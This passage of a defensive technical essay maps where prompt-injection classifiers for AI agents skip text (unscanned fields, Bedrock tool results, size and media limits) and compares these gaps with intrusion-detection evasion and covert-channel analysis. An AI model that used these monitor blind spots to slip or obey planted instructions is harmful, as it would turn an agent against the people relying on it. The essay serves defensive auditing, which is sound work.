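According to Pydantic's documentation, the integration also doesn't check metadata that a tool attaches to its result for the application's own use. This exclusion is clearly safe because the framework never sends the metadata to the model.

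The integration also doesn't check the messages a tool raises when it fails or asks the model to try again. It doesn't check the results of tools that the model's provider runs on its own servers, such as a hosted web search, because those results never pass through the developer's software. Switching from a local search tool to the provider's version would therefore remove the search results from Defender's checks.

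The integration runs immediately after the tool, before other components can change the result. Defender therefore gets the original text, but a later component could add or rewrite something that Defender never checks. Developers can use Pydantic's list of exclusions to look for such gaps before deployment, which they could not easily do from a detection rate alone.

### Skipping by tag and message type

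Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running language models, lets developers mark the text they want its filters to check. In Bedrock's InvokeModel interface, they do this by putting tags around the text. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* gives several reasons for leaving other text untagged. The developer wrote the system prompt, the search results may come from trusted documentation, and the filters may already have checked earlier messages. Checking less text is also faster and cheaper.

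Tags also reduce false alarms. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* notes that a developer's instructions often look like an attack. A bank might tell its model that it is a polite banking assistant, and an attacker might tell the same model that it is a chemistry expert. The wording is similar, so the filter needs the tags to identify the user's text.

A tag is a better basis for skipping text than the text's shape, because a tag can record who wrote the text. But tagging depends on the developer's judgement. For example, search results from a trusted site are safe to skip only if outsiders can't edit the pages. If a prompt has no tags, most of Bedrock's filters check the whole prompt, but the prompt-attack filter checks none of it.

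Bedrock's newer interface, Converse, uses marked blocks instead of tags. Once a developer marks one block, the filters generally ignore everything outside the marked blocks. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* warns that some filters, such as one for banned words, may still apply to the unmarked text. An optional trace shows how much text the filters checked. In AWS's example, a request for a heavy metal playlist, they checked 39 of 72 characters and skipped an instruction to answer only with a list of songs. An operator could use that figure to notice when a change to the application reduces coverage.

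When a developer attaches Bedrock's filters to a Converse call, the filters also skip all tool results, tool definitions and arguments that the model generates for a tool. This excludes much more than StackOne's field filter, which withholds identifiers and similar strings from a classifier. Bedrock's filters don't check any of the text in a tool result, including emails and documents. A developer who has turned on Bedrock's prompt-attack filter could reasonably assume that it covers tool results.

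AWS's *SelectiveContentGuarding* lets administrators choose between two modes, selective and comprehensive, for filters that an organisation enforces, with separate settings for user messages and system prompts. The names suggest that selective mode follows the developer's marks and comprehensive mode checks everything in the message. The reference page doesn't define either mode, so it's unclear from that page whether comprehensive mode covers tool results.

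The same Bedrock filters can check tool results if other software sends them the text. One such program is agentgateway, an open-source gateway between applications and language models. According to *About guardrails*, from the development version of its documentation in December 2026, agentgateway's request checks cover the system prompt, ordinary messages and tool results by default, but not tool arguments, which the model usually writes. Whether Bedrock checks tool results therefore depends on how the developer connects it, and you couldn't tell from the filter's detection rate whether they were covered.

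This default is recent. In November, the release edition of agentgateway's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* said that the check covered only the system prompt and ordinary messages, and that operators had to add tool content themselves. The December development edition includes tool results in the check. Operators may therefore get wider coverage by upgrading, without changing any settings, and those on an older version may not have the coverage that the newer page describes.

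Changing the setting can also reduce coverage by accident, because an operator's list of message types replaces the default list instead of adding to it. An operator who lists only tool arguments would therefore stop checking tool results. Operators can't select tool results for checks that send text to their own service.

### Skipping by source, size and media type

Some applications decide what to skip by tool instead of by field. In the StackOne guide *Indirect Prompt Injection Defense for MCP Tools*, Lebedel recommends labelling each tool by how much the developer trusts its source. Tools that read email, customer records, support tickets or public code get both of Defender's checks, while internal tools, such as those that read configuration files or query an internal database, get neither.

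Lebedel argues that internal sources contain no untrusted text, so scanning them only adds delay. That is probably true of most configuration files. It is less reliable for databases, because a company may run a database itself and still fill it with text from outsiders, as with the bakery supplier's records. Lebedel would scan those because they are customer records, but a developer might label the tool internal because of where the database runs. The label covers the whole tool, so a mistake leaves every field it returns unscanned.

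Size limits can exclude far more text than a field filter does. According to the August documentation, Defender skips any response larger than 1 MB or longer than 10,000 words by default. A response containing 120 emails of 100 words each would exceed the word limit, so neither the pattern scan nor the classifier would check any of them. Operators can choose to scan or block these oversized responses instead. Google Cloud says its screening service, Model Armor, similarly skips attached files and images larger than 4 MB.

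A large response isn't safer than a small one, and outsiders may have written all of it. These size limits presumably exist to control cost and delay. In StackOne's case, blocking oversized responses would keep their unscanned text from the model, but some harmless tasks would fail. Scanning them would take longer, though the classifier already splits text into chunks, so a response doesn't have to fit into one input.

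Media files are another common exclusion. Pydantic's integration doesn't fetch or decode images, audio, video or documents that a tool result refers to, so it can't find instructions inside them. This matters if the application passes the file to a model that can read it. Other products check some media. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes extracting text from documents such as PDFs and screening images, including any text they contain.

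The table lists the main rules. Where a vendor gives no reason, the second column notes that.

| What the software skips | Reason | Does the model still receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strings shaped like identifiers, timestamps or tokens (StackOne's field filter) | Unlikely to contain injections; fewer false alarms and less delay | Yes |
| Fields without a recognised name (StackOne's pattern scan; Pydantic's default) | StackOne treats keys such as "id" as structural; Pydantic gives no reason | Yes |
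| Mapping keys (Pydantic) | None given | Yes |
| Metadata for the application's own use (Pydantic) | None given | No |
| Text outside tags or marked blocks (AWS) | Trusted or already checked; fewer false alarms, lower cost | Yes |
| Tool results in a Converse call (AWS) | None given | Yes |
| Tool arguments (agentgateway's default) | None given, though the model usually writes them | Yes, when the application sends the conversation back |
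| Results from tools labelled internal (Lebedel) | No untrusted text expected; less delay | Yes |
| Responses over 1 MB or 10,000 words (StackOne's August default) | None given | Yes |
| Files and images over 4 MB (Google Cloud) | None given | Depends on the application |
| Images, audio, video and documents (Pydantic) | None given | Only if the application passes on the file |

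## What intrusion detection systems learned about mismatched views

Companies were screening network traffic decades before anyone screened data for language models. A network intrusion detection system, called a monitor below, examines the traffic entering an organisation and raises an alarm when it resembles an attack. The monitor needs the same data as the computer it protects, but their data often differed. Some differences came from how monitors interpreted traffic. Operators created others on purpose, to save time or reduce false alarms, much as a field filter does.

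### How a monitor and a host come to different conclusions

Computers send data over the internet in packets, small blocks with a header and some content. The header has fields such as the destination address and the packet's length. Packets can arrive late, twice or in the wrong order. The receiving computer, or host, discards faulty packets and puts the rest in order before passing the data to a program such as a web server.

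A typical monitor of the 1990s copied packets as they passed, reassembled the data, and searched it for strings from earlier attacks. One monitor could cover a whole site without slowing it down. But an attack succeeds or fails on the host, and the monitor had only the packets. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, pointed out that such a monitor has to predict what the host will do with each packet.

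The prediction can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a host running out of memory and dropping packets that the monitor has already processed. Operating systems also differ in which version they keep when two fragments of a packet overlap and contain different data. Of the six systems Ptacek and Newsham compared, Windows NT and Solaris always kept the older data, while the other four sometimes kept the newer. Solaris followed a different rule for overlaps one layer up, between segments of a connection. Identifying a host's operating system therefore helped only if the monitor also had that system's rule for each layer.

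Ptacek and Newsham named the two ways the monitor's data can differ from the host's. In insertion, the monitor accepts a packet that the host rejects, so the monitor's copy contains extra data. In evasion, the host accepts a packet that the monitor rejects, so the monitor's copy is missing data. Either can defeat a search for a fixed string. If the monitor is searching for "password" and the host receives exactly that, insertion might leave the monitor with "passXword" and evasion with "pasword".

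Evasion produces the kind of blind spot defined earlier, because the host receives data that the monitor never examined. In insertion, the monitor examines everything the host receives but misses the attack because of the extra data around it. Eliminating the blind spot is therefore necessary for reliable detection but not sufficient. Insertion could also affect an injection classifier that scores text the application later withholds from the model. The extra text might cause a false alarm or make the record look more harmless than the part the model receives.

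To prevent both insertion and evasion, the monitor has to be exactly as strict as each host it protects. Making it stricter reduces insertion because it rejects more of the packets that the host would also reject, but it increases evasion because the monitor also rejects some that the host would accept.

### What four products missed in 1998

Ptacek and Newsham tested three commercial detection products (RealSecure, NetRanger and SessionWall-3) and NFR, a monitoring engine that customers could program to do the same job. Every test used the same well-known attack on web servers, which all four products detected when it arrived normally. In 25 further tests, the researchers changed only how the packets carried the attack or set up the connection. As a control, an ordinary host on the same network printed the data it received, which showed whether the attack had arrived.

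None of the four products detected the attack in any test where it arrived in fragments, although hosts routinely reassemble fragments. NFR's failure is the most instructive. A separate test confirmed that it had working code for reassembling fragments, but its string search still failed on connections whose packets arrived in fragments. Someone who tested only the reassembly code would have wrongly concluded that NFR could detect the fragmented attack.

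The results also showed the trade-off between insertion and evasion. Three tests sent invalid data that the host rejected, so a product that raised an alarm had accepted data that the host did not. Another test put the attack in an unusual but valid position, and the host accepted it.

| Product | Tests in which it accepted invalid data | Attack in an unusual valid position |
|---|---|---|
| RealSecure | 3 of 3 | Detected |
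| NFR | 3 of 3 | Detected |
| NetRanger | 1 of 2 | Missed |
| SessionWall-3 | 0 of 3 | Missed |

The two most permissive products caught the valid attack, and the strictest one missed it. This is only an illustration, since it covers four products and the last column shows a single test. Ptacek and Newsham also warned against treating the number of failed tests as a score, because one bug could make a whole group of tests fail. They could run only 20 of the 27 tests on NetRanger, which they reached over the internet through a customer.

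These results cover software from 1998 and show that attackers could have evaded it, but not how often anyone did. The finding about testing is more relevant today. Some of the faults would have appeared in ordinary traffic, and Ptacek and Newsham concluded that vendors had hardly tested for them. A customer who ran the standard attack unmodified would have seen every product detect it.

### Rewriting traffic before anyone reads it

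Better programming could fix some of these faults, such as missing reassembly. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001) argued in *Network Intrusion Detection* that it could not fix the rest, because a monitor can't tell from the packets alone which version of overlapping data a particular host will keep, or whether a packet will reach that host. Raising an alarm at every odd packet isn't a good alternative, because real networks carry a fair amount of strange but harmless traffic.

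A monitor could instead follow every possible interpretation at once, which works when there are few. At the start of a remote login, for example, it may be unclear whether Backspace or Delete erases a character, so the monitor can run two analyses in parallel. But if each ambiguous packet doubles the number of analyses, 20 such packets require more than a million.

Handley and colleagues' solution was a traffic normalizer, a device that sits in the path of incoming traffic and removes ambiguities before the packets reach the monitor or the host. If two versions of the same data conflict, the normalizer can replace the later version with the original. The monitor and the host then receive the same data, so the host's rule for overlaps no longer matters.

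The method depends on the host also receiving the rewritten traffic. Cleaning only the monitor's copy would leave the two views different or increase the difference. StackOne's field filter does something similar by shortening only the classifier's copy of a record.

Handley and colleagues looked for the ambiguities by going through the packet header one field at a time. For each field, they considered its possible values and meanings, how an attacker could exploit them, how the normalizer could respond, and how that response would affect legitimate traffic. The table gives four examples.

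| Header field | Ambiguity | Normalizer's action | Effect on legitimate traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved bit that the standard requires to be zero | Some hosts may discard a packet where it is one | Set it to zero | None |
| Time to live, the number of further network hops allowed | A packet may pass the monitor but expire before the host | Raise it to a safe minimum | Breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool, and may let packets circulate forever in a faulty network |
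| "Don't fragment" flag | An internal link may drop a packet that is too large for it | Clear the flag | Interferes with the way senders find the largest packet a route can carry |
| Optional settings | Hosts may treat them differently | Remove them | Little in practice, apart from making some connection faults harder to diagnose |

"Network Intrusion Detection: Evasion, Traffic Normalization, and End-to-End Protocol Semantics" identifies 73 normalizations for four internet protocols, and the program norm implements 54 of them. Most were optional, because a site that relies on traceroute, for example, might reasonably accept the ambiguity that comes with it. Clearing a packet's reserved bit removes an ambiguity and lets the connection continue. Discarding the packet would also remove the ambiguity, but if a later standard gave the bit a use, connections using it would fail.

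### What the normalizer has to remember

A normalizer can correct some fields by examining one packet, but for others it needs to keep state, which is information about earlier packets. For instance, it has to hold fragments until the whole packet has arrived, and an attacker can try to fill its memory by sending fragments of packets that the attacker never completes. Handley and colleagues limited the memory for fragments and discarded the oldest fragments when that memory was full.

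Under attack, the normalizer stores state for a connection only after a computer inside the site has sent traffic on it, so a flood of fake connections takes up much less memory. Because the normalizer is in the traffic path, it can also stop traffic that it has no capacity to process. A monitor that only copies packets can't do this, so when it is overloaded, traffic continues unchecked. The risk of stopping traffic is that an attacker who overloads the normalizer may be able to interrupt legitimate connections.

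Restarts cause another difficulty, which the paper calls the cold-start problem. When a normalizer starts running, it receives packets from connections that are already open, and it has no record of their agreed settings. Restarts are a normal part of operation, so an attacker who keeps a connection open long enough will probably be connected during one.

When norm receives a packet from outside for an unknown connection, it removes the data and forwards the rest as a probe. If the internal host's reply confirms that the connection exists, norm starts tracking it. The protocol requires the sender to resend the removed data because the host hasn't acknowledged it. This method can't recover the scaling factor for large transfers, because computers agree on it only when a connection opens. A site that wants no ambiguity must either store the factor permanently or disable scaling for everyone,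 which slows fast long-distance connections.

Agents have a simpler version of the cold-start problem. If a developer turns on a classifier midway through a conversation, the model's context may already contain tool results that the classifier has never scored.

Norm's speed was manageable. Handley and colleagues ran it on a PC that cost under $1,000, using 100,000 packets recorded from a laboratory's internet connection. The PC could copy about 727,000 packets per second within memory without examining them. With every check on, norm processed 101,000 packets, or 397 megabits, per second. When the researchers duplicated every packet that used TCP, the internet's main protocol for reliable connections, the rate fell to about 60,000 packets per second. When they cut the traffic into tiny fragments and badly scrambled it, norm handled only 41 megabits per second.

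These measurements exclude the time needed to move packets on and off the network. The researchers estimated that a version built into the operating system could keep up with a connection carrying 100 megabits per second in each direction. The recorded traffic was ordinary, but norm still made 112,308 changes to it, more than one per packet on average. Almost all were simple header edits. Because normalization changed harmless traffic so often, the effect of each change on legitimate users mattered a great deal.

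Some ambiguities remained even with every normalization on. TCP lets a sender mark one character as urgent. Depending on its settings, the receiving program may get "robot", with the marked "b", or "root", without it. Both readings are valid, and the normalizer can't choose between them without knowing the program. Handley and colleagues didn't expect much trouble from this case, because the programs they knew of kept one setting for a whole connection and a monitor could follow both readings.

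### Profiling each host with active mapping

Active mapping, a technique from 2003, leaves the traffic unchanged and gives the monitor more information about the hosts. It profiles the network's layout and the rules each host follows when processing packets. When a packet arrives for a host, the monitor uses that host's profile to interpret it. If a Windows NT machine always keeps the older of two overlapping fragments, the monitor keeps the older one too.

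Handley and colleagues had considered such a database and doubted that anyone could build one for a large site. They also noted that the monitor would need a model of every version of every operating system and application in use. Active mapping reduces the task by covering only the network layout and the basic internet protocols. It avoids the normalizer's side effects on legitimate traffic and adds very little work while the monitor runs. But its profiles can go out of date when someone replaces a machine or updates its software.

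Snort, a widely used open-source monitor, applied a similar idea to web traffic. According to Roelker's *README.http_inspect*, users could configure its web decoder separately for each server, with enough options to imitate any type of web server. Both techniques depend on the host behaving consistently, so that once the monitor has the right rule, it can apply it to new traffic.

### Inspection limits for speed

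Monitors also missed data because their developers or operators had configured them to skip it. Wease (2008), a developer at Sourcefire, which then maintained Snort, explained on the project's mailing list that, to improve performance, Snort limited how much of a web server's reply it inspected.

Cisco, which now develops Snort, documents a similar limit for requests. A positive number makes Snort inspect that many bytes of the first packet, 0 makes it inspect everything, and −1 makes it ignore all traffic from the client. Cisco notes that a limit of 300 bytes typically excludes large cookies at the end of a request's header. The sender can write anything in a cookie, though cookies usually hold identifiers and settings, which makes them plausible to skip. The limit doesn't apply to rules that examine a specific part of the request.

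A user on the mailing list had written a detection rule that didn't raise an alarm until he increased this limit from its default of 300 bytes. He asked whether the default was meant to improve performance even though it would make some rules fail. Combs (2011), another Sourcefire developer, confirmed that it was there to help tune performance. This is only one case, but it shows that such a gap can leave an operator with a correct rule and running software but no alarm.

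Default settings could exclude much more than a long cookie. A message from Houghton (2011) reproduces part of the manual for Snort 2.9.0.5, which lists a default of −1 for POST requests, the type that browsers often use to submit forms. That value made Snort ignore all the data in the request's body. pfSense's *HTTP_Inspect Preprocessor Engine*, a bug report for a firewall product that includes Snort, quotes help text with a clearer warning that setting the inspection depth for server replies too low may cause missed attacks, although changing it may improve performance.

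The meaning of a setting can also change between versions. In Cisco's *HTTP検査インスペクタ*, the Japanese reference for Snort 3's web inspector, a request depth of −1 means no limit. The option has a new name, but an operator who remembered −1 from the older version could easily expect the opposite.

Web application firewalls, which screen requests to a website and can block them, have similar limits. AWS documents that its firewall inspects the first 8 KB of a request's body for some services. For others it inspects the first 16 KB by default, and customers can raise this to 64 KB. The second group includes Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway, which connects AI agents to tools. Even when set to inspect all of a request's headers, the firewall stops after 200 headers or 8 KB, whichever comes first. If it allows a request, it forwards the whole request, including any part it could not inspect.

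Suppose the bakery supplier uses the 16 KB default, and a customer submits a form with a 20 KB body. The firewall rule can treat the oversized body in three ways. "Continue" checks only the first 16 KB, so the last 4 KB can reach the supplier's database unchecked. "Match" treats the request as having triggered the rule, so a blocking rule would block it. "No match" skips the rule. The AWS console makes the supplier choose, but a rule created outside the console uses "continue" unless the supplier changes it.

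AWS recommends writing specific rules to allow the oversized requests that an application needs, then blocking the others. It can also be worth paying the extra charge to inspect bodies above the 16 KB default. In March 2024, AWS raised the default from 8 KB to 16 KB for several services at no additional charge, and the change applied automatically to existing customers (AWS, 2024).

### Rule exclusions for fewer false alarms

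The OWASP CRS project publishes a free set of detection rules for web application firewalls. According to CRS's *False Positives and Tuning*, a new installation has no information about the applications behind it, so legitimate requests may match its generic attack patterns. The project expects operators to handle these false alarms by writing exclusions.

CRS (2026) advises operators to note which rule raised the alarm, the web address, the type of request and the parameter that triggered it. They should then decide whether the application's behaviour is legitimate and, if so, write the exclusion "as narrowly as possible". If customers' delivery notes kept triggering a rule against database attacks, the bakery supplier could turn off that rule for the notes field on that form and leave every other check in place, including that rule's checks on other fields.

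A field filter is much broader than a CRS exclusion. It withholds a string from the classifier altogether, in any record where that kind of string appears. An injection classifier usually produces one overall score, so it has no single rule to turn off while the others keep working. A CRS exclusion is added after someone has investigated an alarm, while a field filter skips strings because their type tends to cause alarms.

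Operators also have reason to recheck their CRS exclusions after an upgrade. The guide to moving from version 3 to version 4 warns that the new exclusions for common applications may cover more or less than the old ones. Operators can leave version 3 blocking attacks while they validate version 4. A company replacing its injection classifier has a similar reason to review the fields it skips, because the new classifier may no longer raise the false alarms that justified skipping them.

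### Where the comparison with field filters holds

A field filter has the effect of an evasion, since the model receives data that the classifier doesn't, but its cause is closer to Snort's 300-byte limit. The software reads the source link in the bakery's record correctly but is set up not to score it. An attacker therefore needs no malformed data, only the ability to write to a skipped field. This makes the gap easier to exploit than a difference in how two computers reassemble packets, but also easier for the defender to find and close, often by changing one setting.

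StackOne's trained filter fits this description less well. Operators can work out in advance exactly what software with a byte limit will skip, but they can't derive a complete list for a trained filter because it makes predictions, as a 1990s monitor did about its hosts.

Agent developers also have an advantage that network operators lacked, because the application assembles the model's input and can give the classifier exactly the same text. Ptacek and Newsham's hardest cases arose because the monitor and the host were different machines at different points on a network. Handley and colleagues acknowledged that running detection on every host would remove the ambiguity, but operators would then have lost the convenience of covering a whole site with a few monitors. An agent's developer often has only one application to change.

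Accidental mismatches can still occur, for example when a component rewrites a result after the scan. The developer can find these by comparing the classifier's input with the model's.

The comparison is weakest on how the model interprets text. A host's code determines how it handles overlapping fragments, so active mapping can record the rule and a monitor can copy it. A language model has no such rule for deciding what counts as an instruction. The same sentence may redirect an agent in one conversation and have no effect in another, and a new version of the model may respond differently in both. A profile of a model could record how often past attacks succeeded, but it wouldn't reliably predict which new attacks would work.

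This also limits normalization. A normalizer can clear a reserved bit because the standard defines its correct value, but there's no standard form of a customer's delivery notes that keeps everything useful and removes every possible instruction. Dates and server-generated identifiers are more like packet headers, since they have a fixed format that software can check without a language model. Filters tend to skip these fields, so normalization may be most practical where the filter doesn't look.

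Delivery and interpretation therefore need different treatment. No monitor can copy the way a language model interprets text, but ordinary software determines which text the model receives, and a developer can check that completely. The network lessons about delivery still apply, and Ptacek and Newsham's control host suggests one way to check it. A tester can put a different harmless marker in each field of a record, then look for the markers in the classifier's input and in the model's. Any marker that appears only in the model's input identifies a field that the classifier skipped. The tester then has to find out whether an outsider can write to that field.

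The field-by-field review also applies to prompt-injection filters, including the last step, which asks what each change would break. For example, removing the bakery's source link would leave the agent unable to answer some questions, while checking the format of a creation date would probably break nothing.

Handley and colleagues were willing to normalize a field even when they knew of no attack that used it. The optional settings in a packet header end with padding, which the receiving host ignores. They found it hard to think of a useful way to manipulate this padding, but they recommended setting it to zero in case they had missed an attack. They saw that padding could carry hidden messages, but so could many other header fields, and they decided that preventing this was not the normalizer's job.

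## What covert-channel capacity says about neglected fields

The padding that Handley and colleagues recommended setting to zero could have carried hidden messages. That makes it a covert channel, a path that can carry information although the system's designers did not intend it to. Computer scientists studied covert channels mainly to stop secrets leaking out of shared computers. An injection travels into the agent instead, but the research includes a method for finding neglected paths and a measure of how much information each can carry.

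### Lampson's bill

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure it can't pass the data back to the program's owner. Even without access to files and messages, the program could hide information in the customer's bill, because the owner receives a copy. It could also vary how hard it works the computer, which another program on the same machine could detect.

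Lampson sorted these paths into three categories. A storage channel is anything the system stores that the confined program can write and an outside program can read, including the lock that shows whether a file is in use. A legitimate channel, such as the bill, has a proper purpose but can carry extra information. Lampson used "covert channel" only for paths that nobody meant for communication at all, such as the load on the machine. Later authors usually count storage channels as covert too, along with timing channels, in which the receiver infers information from how long an operation takes.

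The source link in the bakery supplier's record most resembles Lampson's bill. The supplier has a good reason to collect the link, but the sender can put other text in that field. Lampson expected that restricting the form of the bill would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". To close the leak completely, the customer would have to determine what goes on the bill, and the system would have to enforce that. The supplier already has this kind of control over the record's owner field, because a manager picks the owner from a list of staff.

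Lampson was concerned with secrecy, but covert channels can also let untrusted input in. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, gives the example of an accounts program that prints signed cheques. If the program contains hidden malicious code, someone with little authority can send it input through a covert channel and influence which cheques it prints. In a prompt injection, a stranger's text similarly redirects software that has more authority than the stranger. The attack on the accounts program requires planted code to receive the input, but an injection doesn't, because an agent already reads and acts on text.

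### Finding the paths with a shared resource matrix

Early searches for covert channels were mostly ad hoc, so analysts had little assurance that they had found them all. Kemmerer (1983), in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, proposed a table in which each row is an attribute of something that several programs share, such as whether a file is locked, and each column is an operation, such as opening or locking a file. The analyst writes M where the operation can modify the attribute and R where it can read (reference) it. Only an attribute with both letters in its row can serve as a channel, so the analyst can discard the others immediately.

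A storage channel requires that the sender and receiver can both access the same attribute, the sender can change it, the receiver can detect the change, and the two have some way to start and stay synchronized. In Kemmerer's sample system, a program with read-only access to a file can open it, which prevents a program with write-only access from locking it. The first program can therefore pass one bit to the second by opening the file or leaving it closed, although the access rules don't allow it to send the second program anything.

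An audit of a field filter similarly looks for an attribute that an outsider can change and the model can read. It also needs a column for the classifier. The table applies this method to the bakery supplier's record.

| Field | Customer submits form | Manager assigns owner | Classifier scores record | Model receives record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | M | | | R |
| Creation date | M | | | R |
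| Owner | | M | | R |
| Name | M | | R | R |
| Notes | M | | R | R |
| Source link | M | | | R |

The identifier and creation date have an M in the customer's column because submitting the form makes the database create both. The customer can't write either one but can influence them by choosing which day to submit the form or by submitting several forms to push up the next number. Many operating systems have had the same weakness because they numbered their processes (running programs) in order. A program could tell from the numbers of its own processes whether another program had started one in between. Gligor estimates that this channel could carry 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems, and recommends assigning the numbers at random.

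Three rows of the bakery table have an M from the customer, an R from the model and nothing from the classifier. Kemmerer would next examine each row and discard any that could give the receiver no useful information. A customer who can only influence a number or choose a date can't write an instruction, so the supplier can discard the identifier and the creation date, which leaves the source link.

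The method also finds indirect paths. Suppose a program runs every night and copies the subject line of each customer's latest email into a field called "last contact", which the classifier skips. Customers have no access to that field and the model never receives the emails, but the model does read the field. Under Kemmerer's rule, the supplier adds an R for the subject line to the model's column. The subject line then has an M from the customer and an R from the model, so the supplier knows to examine it. A supplier who checked only which people can edit "last contact" would miss this path.

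Kemmerer says that the matrix increases confidence but can't guarantee that an analyst has found every channel, especially if the analyst works from a description of the system instead of its code. Gligor gives an example from Secure Xenix, a version of the Unix operating system. A matrix for three of its internal variables, based on the reference manuals, left out about half of the relevant operations that an automated analysis of the source code found for one variable, and a third for another. A team that audits an agent from its vendors' documentation should expect gaps too.

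Automated analysis can also produce many false alarms. One tool that Gligor describes reported 117 forbidden information flows in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false. Someone still has to review the results. A business record has far fewer attributes than an operating system, so reviewing its attributes by hand should be manageable for most agents.

### How much a field can carry

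The matrix shows that a path exists but not how much information it can carry. Millen (1987) connected that question to information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. The usual measure is channel capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the standard formula for the capacity of a simple channel, in bits per use:

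C = max [H(X) − H(X | Y)]

X is the value the sender puts in, and Y is the value the receiver gets. H(X), the entropy, measures how uncertain the receiver is about X before seeing Y, and H(X | Y) measures the uncertainty that remains afterward. The difference is how much the receiver learns about X from Y. "Max" means choosing how often the sender uses each value so that the receiver learns the most.

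If the receiver always gets exactly what the sender put in, no uncertainty remains and H(X | Y) is zero. The capacity is then the largest possible value of H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each value. Entropy is highest when all the values are equally likely. With n values, each has a probability of 1/n, and the formula reduces to:

C = log₂ n

Noise lowers the capacity because it leaves the receiver uncertain about what was sent. Suppose a fault reverses a yes/no flag one time in ten. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, so the capacity drops from 1 bit to about 0.53. If the fault reverses the flag half the time, the receiver learns nothing and the capacity is zero.

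Designers can add noise to a covert channel, but the noise also affects honest users. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database that accepts an update only if every user with a higher clearance approves it. One of those users can signal to the person making the update by approving or rejecting it. The system could obscure the signal by making users reject some updates at random. If 13 other users each reject 10% of updates, the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15. But if everyone involved rejects updates at that rate, an honest update needs almost five attempts on average. Random changes would be even less practical in a customer record, since an agent with the wrong identifier would update the wrong customer.

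The table gives the capacity of several kinds of field, assuming no noise and an outsider who can choose any permitted value.

| Field | Possible values | Capacity per record |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no flag | 2 | 1 bit |
| Choice from a list of eight | 8 | 3 bits |
| Date within one year | 365 | 8.5 bits |
| Time within one year, to the second | about 31.5 million | 24.9 bits |
| Random UUID, strictly validated | 2¹²² | 122 bits |
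| 100 free printable characters | 95¹⁰⁰ | about 657 bits |

A UUID is 128 bits long, but the standard fixes six of them to show which type of UUID it is, leaving 122. An outsider can use those 122 bits only by supplying the UUID, as a partner company's software might. If the supplier's own server generates the UUID at random, the field's capacity for an outsider is zero. The last row is based on the 95 printable characters of basic English text, including the space, each of which adds log₂ 95 ≈ 6.57 bits.

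Ordinary English is so predictable that it uses only a small part of the capacity of free text. In 1951, Shannon used people's success at guessing the next letter of a passage to estimate that English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. A clear instruction can fit in 100 characters, which would then contain about 60 to 130 bits. A UUID has roughly the same capacity, but no valid UUID contains a readable sentence.

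Small capacities can also add up. If an agent fetches 50 records and one outsider has chosen a value from the eight-value list in each, those choices can carry up to 150 bits, more than a single UUID. Gligor discusses the same effect in operating systems, where a sender can use several covert channels together. The US government's criteria for secure computers didn't require vendors to consider such combinations, but Gligor recommends doing so when assessing the threat to a particular installation.

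### Speed limits and short messages

The Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's computer security criteria from the 1980s, includes a short chapter on covert-channel speeds called *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. The chapter classifies anything above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and considers channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also recommends that systems be able to log the use of any channel that could exceed one bit every ten seconds.

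Real channels fell on both sides of these limits. Analysts applied the shared resource matrix to a secure network product. The worst channel they found could carry 5,000 bits per second, although Kemmerer gives 20 bits per second as a typical figure. The designers then changed the product to block or slow the channels.

Gligor doubts that the same limits can suit every system and compares two systems. In one, an application uses up to 10,000 satellite images of crops, each containing about two million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second is a hundred times the Orange Book's "high" level, but it would take about 200 seconds to leak one image. In an hour it would leak less than 0.2% of the images, which Gligor considers a negligible threat. The other system generates 64-bit encryption keys that last for a session of about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, slow enough to need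 no logging, would leak a key in under 11 minutes.

An injection is more like the key, because it is short and has to arrive only once. If a customer submits one form a day, with 100 free characters in a field that the classifier skips, the field carries an average of less than 0.008 bits per second. That is far below every limit in the Orange Book, but it is enough for one instruction a day.

Moskowitz and Kang object more generally to relying on capacity. Capacity is a long-run rate, so a channel can have zero capacity and still deliver a short message perfectly. In their example, the first bit takes one tick of a clock, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. After n bits, the average rate is n/(2ⁿ − 1) bits per tick, which approaches zero as n grows, but the first four bits arrive without error in 15 ticks. Another of their zero-capacity channels carries 100 bits in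 the first tick and only noise after that.

They propose adding a small message criterion, which states what message length, transmission time and accuracy a system will tolerate. They recommend no particular values, but suggest tighter limits for more sensitive information.

In a field that the classifier skips, a message can be as long as one record allows. Time offers little protection, because the text can stay in the database for months until someone asks the agent about that customer. Accuracy depends on how the application changes the value before it reaches the model. For example, the application might cut the value off after 40 characters, but that still leaves room for a short instruction. A supplier that wanted to rely on this criterion would therefore need a much stricter length limit or a restriction on which values the field accepts.

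### Altering whatever the legitimate use does not need

*Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk, Fisk and colleagues, 2003) describes a way to remove hidden messages without first detecting them. An active warden is software that alters all the traffic passing through it. The researchers built one for use in a firewall. To decide how much the warden may alter the traffic, they introduced minimal requisite fidelity, a level of accuracy that is good enough for the legitimate user but too low for a hidden message to survive. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which also worked on active wardens, notes that they can also prevent some evasion of intrusion detection.

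How much a warden can remove depends on the type of data. Packet headers follow a specification, so the warden can standardise them much as a normalizer does. Fisk and colleagues conclude that a warden can eliminate some channels in such data completely. A photograph has no comparable specification. The warden can add noise to it, but only as much as viewers will accept.

A business record contains both types of data. If the sales staff only ask which day a customer signed up, the supplier can shorten the creation time to a date, which reduces the field's capacity from 24.9 bits to 8.5 for records from a single year. The identifier also has a fixed format, but the agent needs every digit, so nothing can be removed. The notes are more like the photograph, because no standard form would remove every instruction from them.

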